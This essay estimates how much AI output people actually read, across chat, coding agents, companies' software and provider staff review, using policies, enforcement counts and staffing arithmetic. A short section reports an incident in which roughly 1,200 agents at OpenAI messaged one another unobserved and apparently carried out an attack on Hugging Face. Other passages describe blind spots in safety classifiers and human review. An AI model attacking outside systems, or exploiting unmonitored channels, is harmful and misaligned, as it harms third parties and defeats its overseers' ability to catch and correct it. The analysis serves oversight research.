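So in most of these cases an engineer could skim every line in part of each day. Reading closely enough to follow the code would take most or all of the working day in two of the three rows. These figures cover only code that reached the shared codebase, and the drafts, commands and test runs behind it would add several times as many words.

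Some people at the AI laboratories say they have mostly stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. Two remarks aren't enough to show how common this is, and people who post about their working habits may not be typical, but both remarks fit the arithmetic.

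### Messages between agents in July 2026

Agents can also write to one another, and then even the closing message may have no human recipient. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, its account of an incident at OpenAI the month before. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 each. If these averaged 100 words, which is a guess, they would total 7 million words, and one person would need about 490 hours, or 12 weeks of full-time work, to read them.

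The incident ended in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. The week's delay suggests that nobody at OpenAI was following the agents' messages as they were written. Investigators must have read some of them afterwards, and those count as read here.

### Software that companies build on the models

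Much API traffic has nothing to do with code. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic classified, and the rest were spread over customer service, sales, finance and other fields, each with a few percent at most.

These uses differ greatly in how much of the output reaches a person. A customer service chatbot, like ChatGPT, writes to someone who is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's examples also include agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent business messages. If such an agent examines 500 emails a day and raises five alerts, it produces at least 500 outputs, and staff have a reason to read five of them. Another example is an agent that regularly checks whether a computer system is working. Its output is presumably routine almost every time, and people would read it only after something broke.

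Nobody has published a count of how API outputs divide between these cases. The rapid requests on CompanyX could come from either a batch job with no readers or a popular app with thousands. The range for this channel therefore has to be very wide.

### The ranges for agents and software

The estimate for coding agents assumes ten outputs per instruction. In the middle case for interactive sessions, people read nine in ten closing messages. For each instruction, they also read part of 1.5 other outputs on average, mostly new code, either in the agent's window or later in review. Together, these make up 2.4 of every ten outputs, a read share of 24%. The estimated share is much lower for non-interactive sessions, because people are usually interested only in the final result.

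| Coding agents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that come from interactive sessions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that someone reads the closing message | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Other outputs read in part, per instruction | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Read share in interactive sessions | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| Read share in non-interactive sessions | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Read share of all outputs | 5% | 16% | 43% |

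The numbers of outputs per instruction come from measurements, but the split between interactive and other sessions and the reading rates are guesses. The evidence on approvals and reviews makes the high case look unlikely for 2026, because developers would have to read four intermediate outputs for every instruction, even though a quarter of sessions start with approval prompts turned off.

The share of words read is estimated by dividing the number a person reads per instruction by Anthropic's average of 2,400 words per instruction. In the middle case, a person reads 250 words, of which about 100 come from the closing message, 80 from the code, and the rest from commands and remarks along the way. The figure for code assumes that each four-turn session leads to one pull request of 66 lines, at ten words a line, and that people read half of it. The low case is 40 words, a glance at the closing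 message, and the high case is 700. The low, middle and high cases correspond to 2%, 10% and 29% of the words in interactive sessions. If people read between none and 5% of the words in non-interactive sessions, the shares for all sessions are about 1%, 7% and 24%.

For companies' software, the main assumption is that 10% to 60% of outputs go to a person who is waiting for them. The other assumptions are that these people read as much as chat users do, using the ranges in the previous section, and that staff read 1% to 10% of the remaining outputs, for example when they check a sample of labels.

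| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents: outputs read at least in part | 5% | 16% | 43% |
| Coding agents: words read | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| Companies' software: outputs that go to a waiting person | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Companies' software: outputs read at least in part | 8% | 28% | 61% |
| Companies' software: words read | 3% | 16% | 47% |

The word figures leave out hidden reasoning, as the chat figures do. If Anthropic's 2,400 words include some hidden reasoning, the shares for coding agents are a little too low.

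The share of outputs that go to a waiting person matters most for companies' software, and providers could estimate it from their own records. An app that shows text to a person as the model writes it usually requests the output in pieces, which a batch job doesn't need to do. Aubakirova and colleagues' records from OpenRouter include this setting for every request. Some agents also request output in pieces, so counting these requests would overstate how many people are waiting, but it would give a measured upper limit in place of a guess of 10% to 60%.

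## How much the providers' own staff read

The last possible readers are the providers' employees and contractors, some of whom read conversations as part of their job, including answers that the requester never finished or opened. Company policies limit when they may do this, and even without those limits there would be too much traffic for them to read it all.

### How a conversation reaches an employee

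Staff see some conversations because automated systems flag them. Providers run *classifiers*, programs that score a conversation for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic runs several at once during a conversation, each looking for one kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). These classifiers are Claude models prompted or trained for the task. A flagged conversation may never reach a human reader, because software can also block an answer or ban an account by itself.

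Users send in other conversations by pressing a thumbs-down button or filling in a report form. Providers also pick some conversations to check how good the answers are. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones for the model to learn from. Police and courts can demand a user's conversations. The employee who collects them may read very little, but the investigator who receives them may read everything, and this estimate counts investigators as reviewers.

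Permission to train on a conversation doesn't mean that anyone reads it, since software can feed millions of conversations into training automatically. Anthropic's human trainers review Claude's responses during training, but those responses are mostly separate from the answers customers receive, so the published volumes don't include them.

### What the written policies allow

OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff or contractors may open content from a personal ChatGPT account. They may do so to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with a support request or technical fault, handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs every access. It also sends selected portions of content to outside companies for labelling and safety work.

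Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. The outside companies receive the chats without users' account details. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) does not give the percentage of chats reviewed. Users can stop quality reviews of their chats by turning off the Keep activity setting, but reviewers may still read the chats for safety reasons. Google also collects the model's "thinking steps", and reviewers see some of the data it collects, so a Google contractor may occasionally read reasoning that the user never saw.

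Anthropic has the narrowest rule of the three for personal accounts. Its employees can open a conversation only if the user agrees to share it as feedback or designated safety staff need it to enforce the company's usage rules, so the rule doesn't allow routine sampling for quality.

| Service | When staff or contractors may read | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Abuse, support, legal matters, model improvement | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with some exceptions |
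| Gemini, personal accounts | Quality, safety, feedback | 18 months by default, 72 hours with Keep activity off, up to 3 years after human review |
| Claude, personal accounts | Feedback, enforcement of the rules on use | Up to 30 days after deletion, 2 years if flagged, 5 years for training or feedback |
| Gemini in Google Workspace | Only with the customer's permission | As the customer's administrator decides |
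| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Only images flagged as possible child abuse | No retention after the request, apart from those images |
| Anthropic's most capable models, for business customers who previously had zero data retention | Mainly flagged content | 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires it |

Nobody can read a conversation after the company deletes it, so retention periods limit how long staff have to review one. For a Gemini chat held with Keep activity off, that is normally three days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the classifier's score for seven, which could leave up to five years when nobody can check whether the score was right.

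Business customers get the strongest protection. Google (2026) promises organisations that use its office software that nobody will review their content without permission. OpenAI doesn't train on business content by default. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, describes much narrower grounds for opening ChatGPT Enterprise conversations than for personal ones. For eligible API customers with "zero data retention", OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing the request, and its staff can't review them.

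These exemptions matter for the estimate because requesters read the smallest share of output from coding agents and companies' software, and much of that traffic belongs to business customers. The providers' staff therefore have the least access to the outputs that are least likely to have had any other reader.

### Anthropic's exception for its most capable models

Anthropic narrowed its exemption on June 9, 2026. To use Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or any later model of similar ability, business customers with zero data retention must now let Anthropic or their cloud platform keep inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of the same forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each variation might look harmless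 or merely odd to someone who read it alone.

Under this policy, staff rarely read stored conversations. By default, no employee can open them. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when a classifier has flagged something, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change.

In August, OpenAI took a different approach to the same problem, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across a customer's related requests while the content stays on the customer's machines. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives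 the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can send OpenAI the content, for instance to appeal.

Under this design, nobody at OpenAI reads even the flagged conversations unless the customer shares them. Someone at the customer's company might read them, and would then be the reviewer. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material. The system doesn't cover personal ChatGPT accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

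In September, OpenAI announced Private Intelligence at its developer conference. 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, lists it as a way to carry out safety review without storing content, and optionally keep the model's processing private too. OpenAI had planned to start releasing Private Safety Processing that month, so Private Intelligence is probably either a new name for it or a package that includes it.

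### Summaries in place of conversations

Staff can also learn what people do with a model without reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose and tried on one million conversations from personal Claude accounts.

Clio first uses a model to record the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out private details. It then groups conversations with similar topics. A model writes a title and summary for each group, and Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Before the analyst sees anything, Clio discards groups from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. An analyst might see a group titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (text written to rank well in search engines) and ask the safety team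 to look into it.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Reading that many at 30 seconds each would take one person 833 hours, or about 104 working days, and would cost far more.

An analyst can therefore form a fair picture of a million conversations without reading any of them, so none of those outputs counts as read. Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam through the free version of Claude. But because Clio's privacy rules drop groups that are too small, an analyst won't see the conversations of a single user who is planning something dangerous on one account. Tamkin and colleagues also left out business customers, so Clio's results don't cover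 most of the traffic that the providers' reviewers can't read.

### Accounts banned and appeals filed

Providers publish some counts of their enforcement work. For each of three half-years, Anthropic reported how many accounts it banned, how many bans users appealed, and how many it reversed (Anthropic, 2025, two reports; Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
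| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Anthropic banned about 7,900 accounts a day in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't report how many of those bans involved a person, so the figure doesn't show how many conversations staff read. The grounds for bans in the latest report include breaking the rule on supported countries, which software can enforce from a user's location without anyone reading a conversation. The earlier reports list only the usage policy, so the doubling of bans may partly reflect a wider definition.

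Appeals are a slightly better sign of human work, because a banned user is asking the company to look again. Anthropic received about 280 a day, but it doesn't say whether a person decides them. About 3% succeeded, which could mean that the original decisions were nearly always right or that the second look was quick. Over 96% of the bans drew no appeal, perhaps because many of the accounts belonged to spammers who opened new ones.

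These figures allow a generous estimate of how many outputs people read in this work. If staff read ten outputs before every ban and ten more for every appeal, they would have read 15 million in six months, or about 82,000 a day. That would be 0.003% of the 3 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in August 2025. At 30 seconds each, 85 people could read that many in a day. The real number is probably much lower, because staff are unlikely to have read ten outputs from each of 1.45 million accounts.

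### Reports to child-protection bodies and legal demands

US companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, or about 700 reports a day, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024, TechStory reported.

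Someone probably looked at most of this content, since OpenAI describes a manual review of flagged images and NCMEC also reviews the reports. But users presumably uploaded or typed much of it, so that part wasn't model output. The number of reports also differs from the number of offenders or separate images, because OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content.

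The count also depends heavily on the method of detection. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. It first compared uploaded images only with a database of known abuse images, but in the second half it added classifiers, which can detect material that isn't in the database. Users may have uploaded more too, but the increase doesn't mean that either abuse or human review rose eightfold.

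Legal demands account for very little reading. OpenAI received 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other records and 28 emergency requests. The 1,252 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella averaged about 160 conversations each. If every content request produced a history of that length and an investigator read all of it, investigators would read about 130 conversations a day. OpenAI reports US national security requests separately and only in ranges, so the true total is a little higher.

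### Reports and feedback from users

Reading user feedback could require a much larger team. Google says specially trained teams review feedback on Gemini and the conversations attached to it, which can include the previous 24 hours of chats. If 1% of Gemini's 950 million monthly users sent feedback on one answer a month (1% is the low end of the estimate that Chang and colleagues cite), Google would receive about 317,000 items a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 330 people, and reading a day of chats with each item would take many more. Either Google has a team of that size for feedback alone, or people read only some of it.

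In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old ChatGPT user and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers. After two weeks they had one reply, which didn't indicate which report it was about, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This small test is only weak evidence that reports don't always get much attention, because a company can read a report without answering it.

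The most useful figure would be the number of flagged conversations that a person then opened. OpenAI logs all access to user content, and Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a conversation kept under its 30-day rule, so both could publish at least a partial count without collecting new data or revealing what the conversations contained.

### The staffing sum

The size of the workforce gives another limit. Suppose a company wanted people to read a random 1% of 3 billion messages a day, spending 30 seconds on each. A reviewer who worked eight hours without a break would get through 960. The company would need

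$$\frac{3 \times 10^{9} \times 0.01 \times 30}{8 \times 3600} = 31{,}250 \text{ reviewers.}$$

At ordinary reading speed, a person can read only 120 words in 30 seconds. Replies in WildChat averaged about 390 words, which take 98 seconds to read. The next table shows the number of reviewers needed at 30 and 98 seconds per reply.

| Share of messages read | Outputs a day | Reviewers, 30 seconds each | Reviewers, 98 seconds each |
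|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 31,250 | 102,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 3,125 | 10,200 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 313 | 1,020 |
| 0.001% | 30,000 | 31 | 102 |

All these figures are too low for a real team. People use ChatGPT seven days a week and reviewers work five, which adds 40%. If ChatGPT now handles 5.1 billion messages a day, as estimated earlier, that adds another 70%. Reviewers may also need to read earlier messages to understand an answer. Work by agents takes longest to review, since one person could read only 12 average Claude Code sessions in a day.

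Anthropic and OpenAI don't state the size of their review teams in these policies and enforcement figures. Anthropic's EU report, where such a number might appear, describes the classifiers in some detail but gives no headcount. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, also written to meet EU rules, is a commentary on separate data files. The closest indication of size is Anthropic's phrase "a small set of approved reviewers", which applies only to conversations kept under the 30-day rule. That phrase could describe a few dozen people, or perhaps a few hundred, but clearly not 31,000.

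The cost of reading the 1% sample would be high, but it alone wouldn't rule the sample out. At an assumed $20 an hour, 31,250 reviewers would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year, which is roughly 7% of OpenAI's revenue at its second-quarter rate. User privacy is probably the bigger obstacle, because strangers would read 30 million answers a day, most of them to people who had done nothing wrong.

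### Reading what a classifier flags or reading at random

If people can read only 300,000 of 3 billion messages a day, they can find far more misuse by reading messages flagged by a classifier than by reading a random sample. Suppose one message in 100,000 involves serious misuse, or 30,000 a day. A random sample of 300,000 would contain about three of them. A classifier that caught 90% of the misuse and wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would flag 27,000 bad messages and about 300,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read 300,000 of the flagged messages would find nearly 25,000 cases, about 8,000 times as many as in the random sample.

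The rates are invented, but the advantage would be large at any reasonable rates as long as misuse is rare. Targeted review also protects users' privacy somewhat better, though less than one might think. In the example, more than nine in ten of the flagged messages reviewers read are harmless.

Critics of targeted review can object that reviewers see only what a classifier has flagged. The classifier in the example misses 3,000 cases a day, and reviewers won't find them by reading flagged messages. If the company trains its next classifier on the reviewers' decisions, the problem can get worse, because the new classifier gets better at detecting the kinds of misuse that the old one already caught. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of the same family of models that they monitor, so they may also miss a harmful answer that Claude doesn't recognise as harmful.

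This objection is right about the blind spot, but random reading is a weak remedy for it on any scale a company could afford. The 3,000 missed cases are one in a million of the messages the classifier let through. A daily random sample of 300,000 of those messages would contain no missed cases on about three days out of four. Finding none would prove little, because when a random sample of $n$ items contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 300,000 messages that's one in 100,000, or 30,000 missed cases a day, ten times the real number.

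Random reading works much better for common faults. If 5% of answers contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 10,000 would measure that rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. If 30 seconds were enough to spot the mistake, about ten people could read the sample in a day. Reading only flagged conversations would badly distort the figure, because the classifier is designed to detect misuse and most wrong answers don't involve misuse. The better method therefore depends on whether the company wants to find rare abuse or learn how good its ordinary answers are.

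Automatically grouping conversations seems more promising than either kind of reading for finding abuse that classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups with the scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers and found kinds of conversation that the classifiers flagged too often or too rarely. They could then improve the classifiers without having someone read thousands of harmless chats. This approach still misses a lone user whose conversations Clio discards and whose messages the classifier doesn't flag, and probably nobody except that user reads the answers.

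### The range for staff reading

The estimates below are judgements, and they cover a chat service the size of ChatGPT in August 2025 and business traffic. The chat figures rest mainly on the staffing calculation. At 30 seconds an output, the low case needs about 30 full-time readers and the high case about 3,000. The business figures are lower because of the exemptions.

| Share of outputs that provider staff or contractors read | Low | Middle | High |
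|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps, personal accounts | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Coding agents and companies' software, business customers | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

In the middle case, requesters already read 85% of chat answers at least in part, so most of the answers staff read have already had a reader. If staff picked answers without regard to whether the requester had read them, only 15% of the ones they read would have had no earlier reader, and the share of answers with at least one reader would rise from 85% to 85.0015%. Flagged answers are probably less likely to have had a reader, since some of them went to automated spam accounts. But even if none of the answers staff read had an earlier reader, the share would rise only to 85.01%. If 31,250 people read a random 1% sample, it would rise only to 85.15%.

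## Combining the figures into an estimate

A short search found no published estimates of how much AI output people read. A provider may well have an internal estimate, but the public figures that sound similar measure something else.

### Figures that come close

Some of the figures cover what AI writes. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) describes an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that about half of new online news articles, blog posts and listicles are mainly AI-generated. Pew Research Center ran a detector on 10,000 random English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10%. Neither figure shows whether anyone read the pages, and most model outputs never become web pages.

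Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It's Not What You Think* (2026) cites an estimate by the startup EntelligenceAI that 18 cents of every dollar spent on AI turns into shipped product. This figure can't be converted into the share of outputs that people read either, because code can ship unread and a developer may read a draft closely before throwing it away.

*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares 496 human-written articles with AI rewrites. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted that the rewrites would take slightly less time to read in total but more time per word, so 240 words a minute may be a little fast for AI text. The predicted times assume that someone reads the article.

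OpenRouter's classification of its own traffic comes closest. It scores each API key (the credential that identifies a customer's software) on seven signals, including how often the key calls tools and how long it pauses between requests, and labels the key agentic, mixed or human. By August 2026, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese article on the same data, explains that people pause to read, think and type, while agents keep going. The labels show who is probably sending the requests, not who reads the outputs. But OpenRouter already measures the pauses, so it could also count the outputs followed by another request too soon for anyone to have read them.

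### The formula

If $w_c$ is a channel's share of all outputs and $r_c$ is the fraction of its outputs that people read, the first section's formula for the overall read share becomes

$$R = \sum_c w_c \, r_c$$

Where both the requester and a reviewer may read an output, $q$ is the requester's chance of reading it and $v$ is the reviewer's. The chance that at least one of them reads it is

$$r = 1 - (1-q)(1-v) = q + v(1-q).$$

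This assumes the two choices are independent. If they aren't, the true value can be anywhere from the larger of $q$ and $v$ to $q + v$, capped at 100%.

The estimate for code depends on whether developers and reviewers choose what to read independently. He et al. found that people reviewed 68% of pull requests by April 2026. If developers also read half of their agents' changes, the read share is 84% assuming independence. It could be as low as 68% if developers and reviewers skip the same dull files, or as high as 100% if reviewers read everything the developers skipped.

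Review by the providers' own staff adds at most $v$, which the previous section estimated at no more than 0.1%, so the result depends almost entirely on how much requesters read and on the mix of traffic. The estimate for coding agents already includes reading by colleagues.

### The mix of traffic

The volumes below are for services outside China, because the Chinese totals have no breakdown by channel.

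**Chat.** The middle estimate is 8 billion messages a day, combining an estimated 5.1 billion for ChatGPT with about 3 billion for Gemini and every other chat app. The ChatGPT figure assumes that use per person has stayed constant since August 2025. It may be too low, since OpenAI says users send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). That comparison may leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT, which would exaggerate the growth. The high estimate is about 12 billion, which raises the ChatGPT figure by half and adds the 4 billion ceiling for Gemini. The low estimate is 6 billion.

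AI Overviews, the model-written summaries on Google's results pages, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May, according to *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). The estimate uses a guess of one AI answer per user per day.

**Agents and companies' software.** Google's API handles about 46 trillion tokens a day. Tripling that to allow for OpenAI and Anthropic gives roughly 140 trillion. On OpenRouter, agents account for 84% of tokens, excluding the mixed group. If the same share applies here, agents account for about 116 trillion tokens a day. The estimate treats all of these agents as coding agents.

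At the 154,000 tokens per request that Zhu and colleagues recorded, those agents would make 0.8 billion requests a day. At 24,000 tokens per request, they would make about 5 billion. The middle case is 1.5 billion, because agents on OpenRouter probably hold shorter conversations than those 43 developers' agents. Cached text makes up a little over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, compared with nearly 96% of the developers' input. 新智元 also reports an average of nearly 70% across requests, so the typical agent request contains an even smaller share of repeated text.

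The remaining 22 trillion tokens come to 3.5 billion requests a day if requests are OpenRouter's average length, and 17 billion if they are the length of a short API call. The middle case is 8 billion.

OpenRouter's classification can't replace this arithmetic, because agents' share of requests depends on how many tokens each request uses. Agents use 5.2 times as many tokens as humans. At 154,000 tokens per agent request and an assumed 2,000 per human request, agents would make only about 6% of the two groups' requests. If an agent's request averaged 6,260 tokens, as on CompanyX, their share would be 62%.

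The size of the mixed group is also unclear. OpenRouter handles about 28 trillion tokens a week, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. If the figures for agents and humans are weekly, the mixed group is the largest of the three, at about 19 trillion. If they are daily, they add up to more than 28 trillion a week. This estimate uses only the ratio of agent to human tokens.

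### Inputs

"Low" and "high" refer to the share that people read, so the low case has the most software traffic. Where a reading rate has two values, the first is for outputs read at least in part and the second is for visible words.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers a day | 6 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | Inferred from OpenAI's and Google's user and message counts |
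| Background calls per chat answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Guessed |
| AI search answers a day | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | Guessed from Google's user count |
| Coding-agent requests a day | 5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.8 billion | Inferred from Google's token rate and Zhu and colleagues' logs |
| Companies' software, requests a day | 17 billion | 8 billion | 3.5 billion | Inferred from Google's token rate and Aubakirova and colleagues' averages |
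| Chat read | 70%, 25% | 85%, 50% | 95%, 75% | Guessed, guided by Chang and colleagues and Mei and colleagues |
| Background calls read | 5% | 20% | 50% | Guessed |
| Search read | 30%, 10% | 55%, 30% | 80%, 60% | Guessed |
| Coding agents read | 5%, 1% | 16%, 7% | 43%, 24% | Guessed, using Anthropic's measured outputs and words per instruction |
| Companies' software read | 8%, 3% | 28%, 16% | 61%, 47% | Guessed |
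| Software outputs with a person waiting | 10% | 30% | 60% | Guessed |
| Agent requests from interactive sessions | 40% | 60% | 80% | Guessed |
| Closing messages read | 70% | 90% | 100% | Guessed |
| Visible words per chat answer | 400 | 400 | 400 | Measured in WildChat by Yan and colleagues |
| Visible words per agent output | 240 | 240 | 240 | Measured by Anthropic |
| Visible words per software output | 120 | 120 | 120 | Inferred from OpenRouter's average |
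| Visible words per search answer | 150 | 150 | 150 | Guessed |
| Words per background output | 10 | 10 | 10 | Guessed |
| Hidden reasoning, share of all output | 80% | 40% | 20% | Inferred from measurements in *ServeGen* and by Zhu and colleagues |
| Chat answers read by staff | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Guessed |
| Business outputs read by staff | 0% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | Guessed |

Even the measured inputs come from particular groups of users, so applying them to all traffic involves some guesswork.

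### Results

In the middle case there are 24 billion requests a day, including 4 billion background calls by chat apps. In billions, the read share of requests is

$$R = \frac{8(0.85) + 4(0.20) + 2.5(0.55) + 1.5(0.16) + 8(0.28)}{24} = \frac{11.5}{24} \approx 48\%.$$

The next table counts these as instructions: chat messages, searches, messages from people using a company's app, and instructions to interactive coding agents, at ten requests each. It excludes scheduled jobs because one person can set up a job that makes millions of requests. In the middle case, people give about 13 billion instructions a day, and someone reads at least part of the result for 10.3 billion of them.

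| Unit | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions with a result that someone reads at least in part | 60% | 79% | 93% |
| Requests with an output that someone reads at least in part | 19% | 48% | 82% |
| Visible output words that someone reads | 12% | 38% | 70% |
| All output words, including hidden reasoning | 2% | 23% | 56% |

The low case uses the low value for every input and the high case uses the high value, so the truth is unlikely to be near either end. The range between them isn't a confidence interval, because most of the inputs are guesses with no known probability.

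The middle case implies that people read about 1.9 trillion words of AI output a day. That is about 760 words, or three minutes of reading, for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews in a month, so people would have time to read that much.

The total number of words looks less plausible. The middle case has about 8 trillion output words a day including hidden reasoning, or 11 trillion tokens. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a speaker in a December 2025 interview who guessed that one AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. If three companies each did so and people still read 1.9 trillion words, the share of output words that people read would fall from 23% to about 8%. The speaker's figure is also a guess, but it is the only one found for tokens generated rather than processed, and it suggests that 23% is too high.

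### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, one input at a time moves from its middle value to its low and high values while the others stay fixed. Search volume is the same in all three cases, so its row uses 1 billion and 10 billion answers a day. The rows are ordered by their effect on requests. Where the input is a reading rate, the right-hand column uses the rate for words.

| Input changed | Requests (middle case 48%) | All output words (middle case 23%) |
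|---|---|---|
| Companies' software read | 41% to 59% | 22% to 27% |
| Volume of companies' software | 42% to 52% | 21% to 25% |
| Chat read | 43% to 51% | 13% to 33% |
| Background calls per chat answer | 44% to 52% | No real change |
| Background calls read | 45% to 53% | No real change |
| Volume of chat | 46% to 51% | 22% to 25% |
| Search read | 45% to 50% | 22% to 24% |
| Volume of coding agents | 44% to 49% | 20% to 24% |
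| Coding agents read | 47% to 49% | 23% to 24% |
| Volume of search | 47% to 49% | 22% to 23% |
| Hidden reasoning | No change | 8% to 31% |
| Staff reading | Under 0.01 points | Under 0.01 points |

For requests, the greatest uncertainty is how much of companies' software has a person waiting for the response. For words, it is hidden reasoning, followed by how much of a chat answer people read. The share of instructions depends mostly on how much of a chat answer people read, and it ranges from 67% to 87% if people using companies' apps read as chat users do.

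Coding agents have little effect on the share of requests whose output people read. In the middle case, they account for most of the API tokens but only 6% of all requests, which may be too low. On one frontier model on OpenRouter, 46% of outputs ended in a tool call, according to ontargetish's *AI agents now burn more tokens than humans, blowing enterprise budgets*. The site is a weak source, and not every tool call comes from a coding agent. But even if coding agents made half of the 9.5 billion requests split between them and companies' software in the middle case, the read share would fall only from 48% to 46%, because people don't read much of the output from companies' software either.

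### Ways to get the estimate wrong

Companies' tokens aren't a common unit, so adding their totals gives a number with no clear meaning. As a result, totals can contradict each other. OpenRouter's chief operating officer estimates that its 28 trillion tokens a week are about 1% of the world's AI traffic, which would put the world total at 400 trillion a day. But China alone reported over 500 trillion a day for June.

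Combining figures from different months can distort customers' share of Google's tokens. Google's API processed about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, according to Pichai, or 26% of Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens that month. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports a rate of nearly 32 billion in October. Dividing October's API rate by May's total gives 44%, although customers' share may not have changed. Recalculating the ratio with both figures from the same month can reveal the error.

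Adding the totals can count some requests twice, because a request to Claude through OpenRouter or a cloud reseller can appear in two companies' totals. When this happens, the combined total rises as customers switch from buying directly to buying through a reseller. If a fifth of the agent and software requests in the middle case were duplicates, removing them would raise the share of outputs that a human reads from 48% to 50%.

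**Treating displayed text as read.** The middle case would rise from 48% to 62% if people read every chat answer, search answer, output in an interactive agent session and software output with a person waiting. The implied reading time wouldn't reveal the mistake, because people have several minutes a day to spare. A better test is whether the share of words read falls as answers get longer, as it does in the gaze data. An estimate that gives the same share for 100 words and 900 words is probably measuring displayed text.

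**Leaving out companies' internal use.** Google's own developer tools were processing over 3 trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. Pichai doesn't make clear whether Google's published total includes these tokens. At 154,000 tokens per request, they would amount to only about 20 million requests a day, so leaving them out barely changes the share of requests whose output a person reads. The omission matters more for token counts, because these tokens equal about 3% of Google's total and were doubling every few weeks. The error would appear as a jump in a company's total with no matching growth in users or customers.

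OpenAI's *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* reports 22 million requests a second, or 1.9 trillion a day. These are requests to the system that stores data for ChatGPT, not to a model. Counting them as model requests would give about 370 requests for every ChatGPT message.

### What holds and what reverses

Some results hold for every combination of the inputs in the table. Each day, people read at least part of about 5 billion or more outputs, and nearly 3 billion or more go completely unread. Most coding-agent outputs go unread, since their read share is only 43% even in the high case. Moving requests from chat to agents or companies' software lowers the overall read share, because the highest rate for software, 61%, is below the lowest for chat, 70%.

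That doesn't show that the share of outputs people read has been falling. Agents' token use on OpenRouter grew about 14-fold between February and August 2026, while humans' grew 2.8-fold, but longer conversations may explain much of the agents' growth. Chat has grown quickly too. Pichai said daily requests in the Gemini app had risen more than sevenfold in the year to May, while monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million. The average user was therefore making about three times as many requests.

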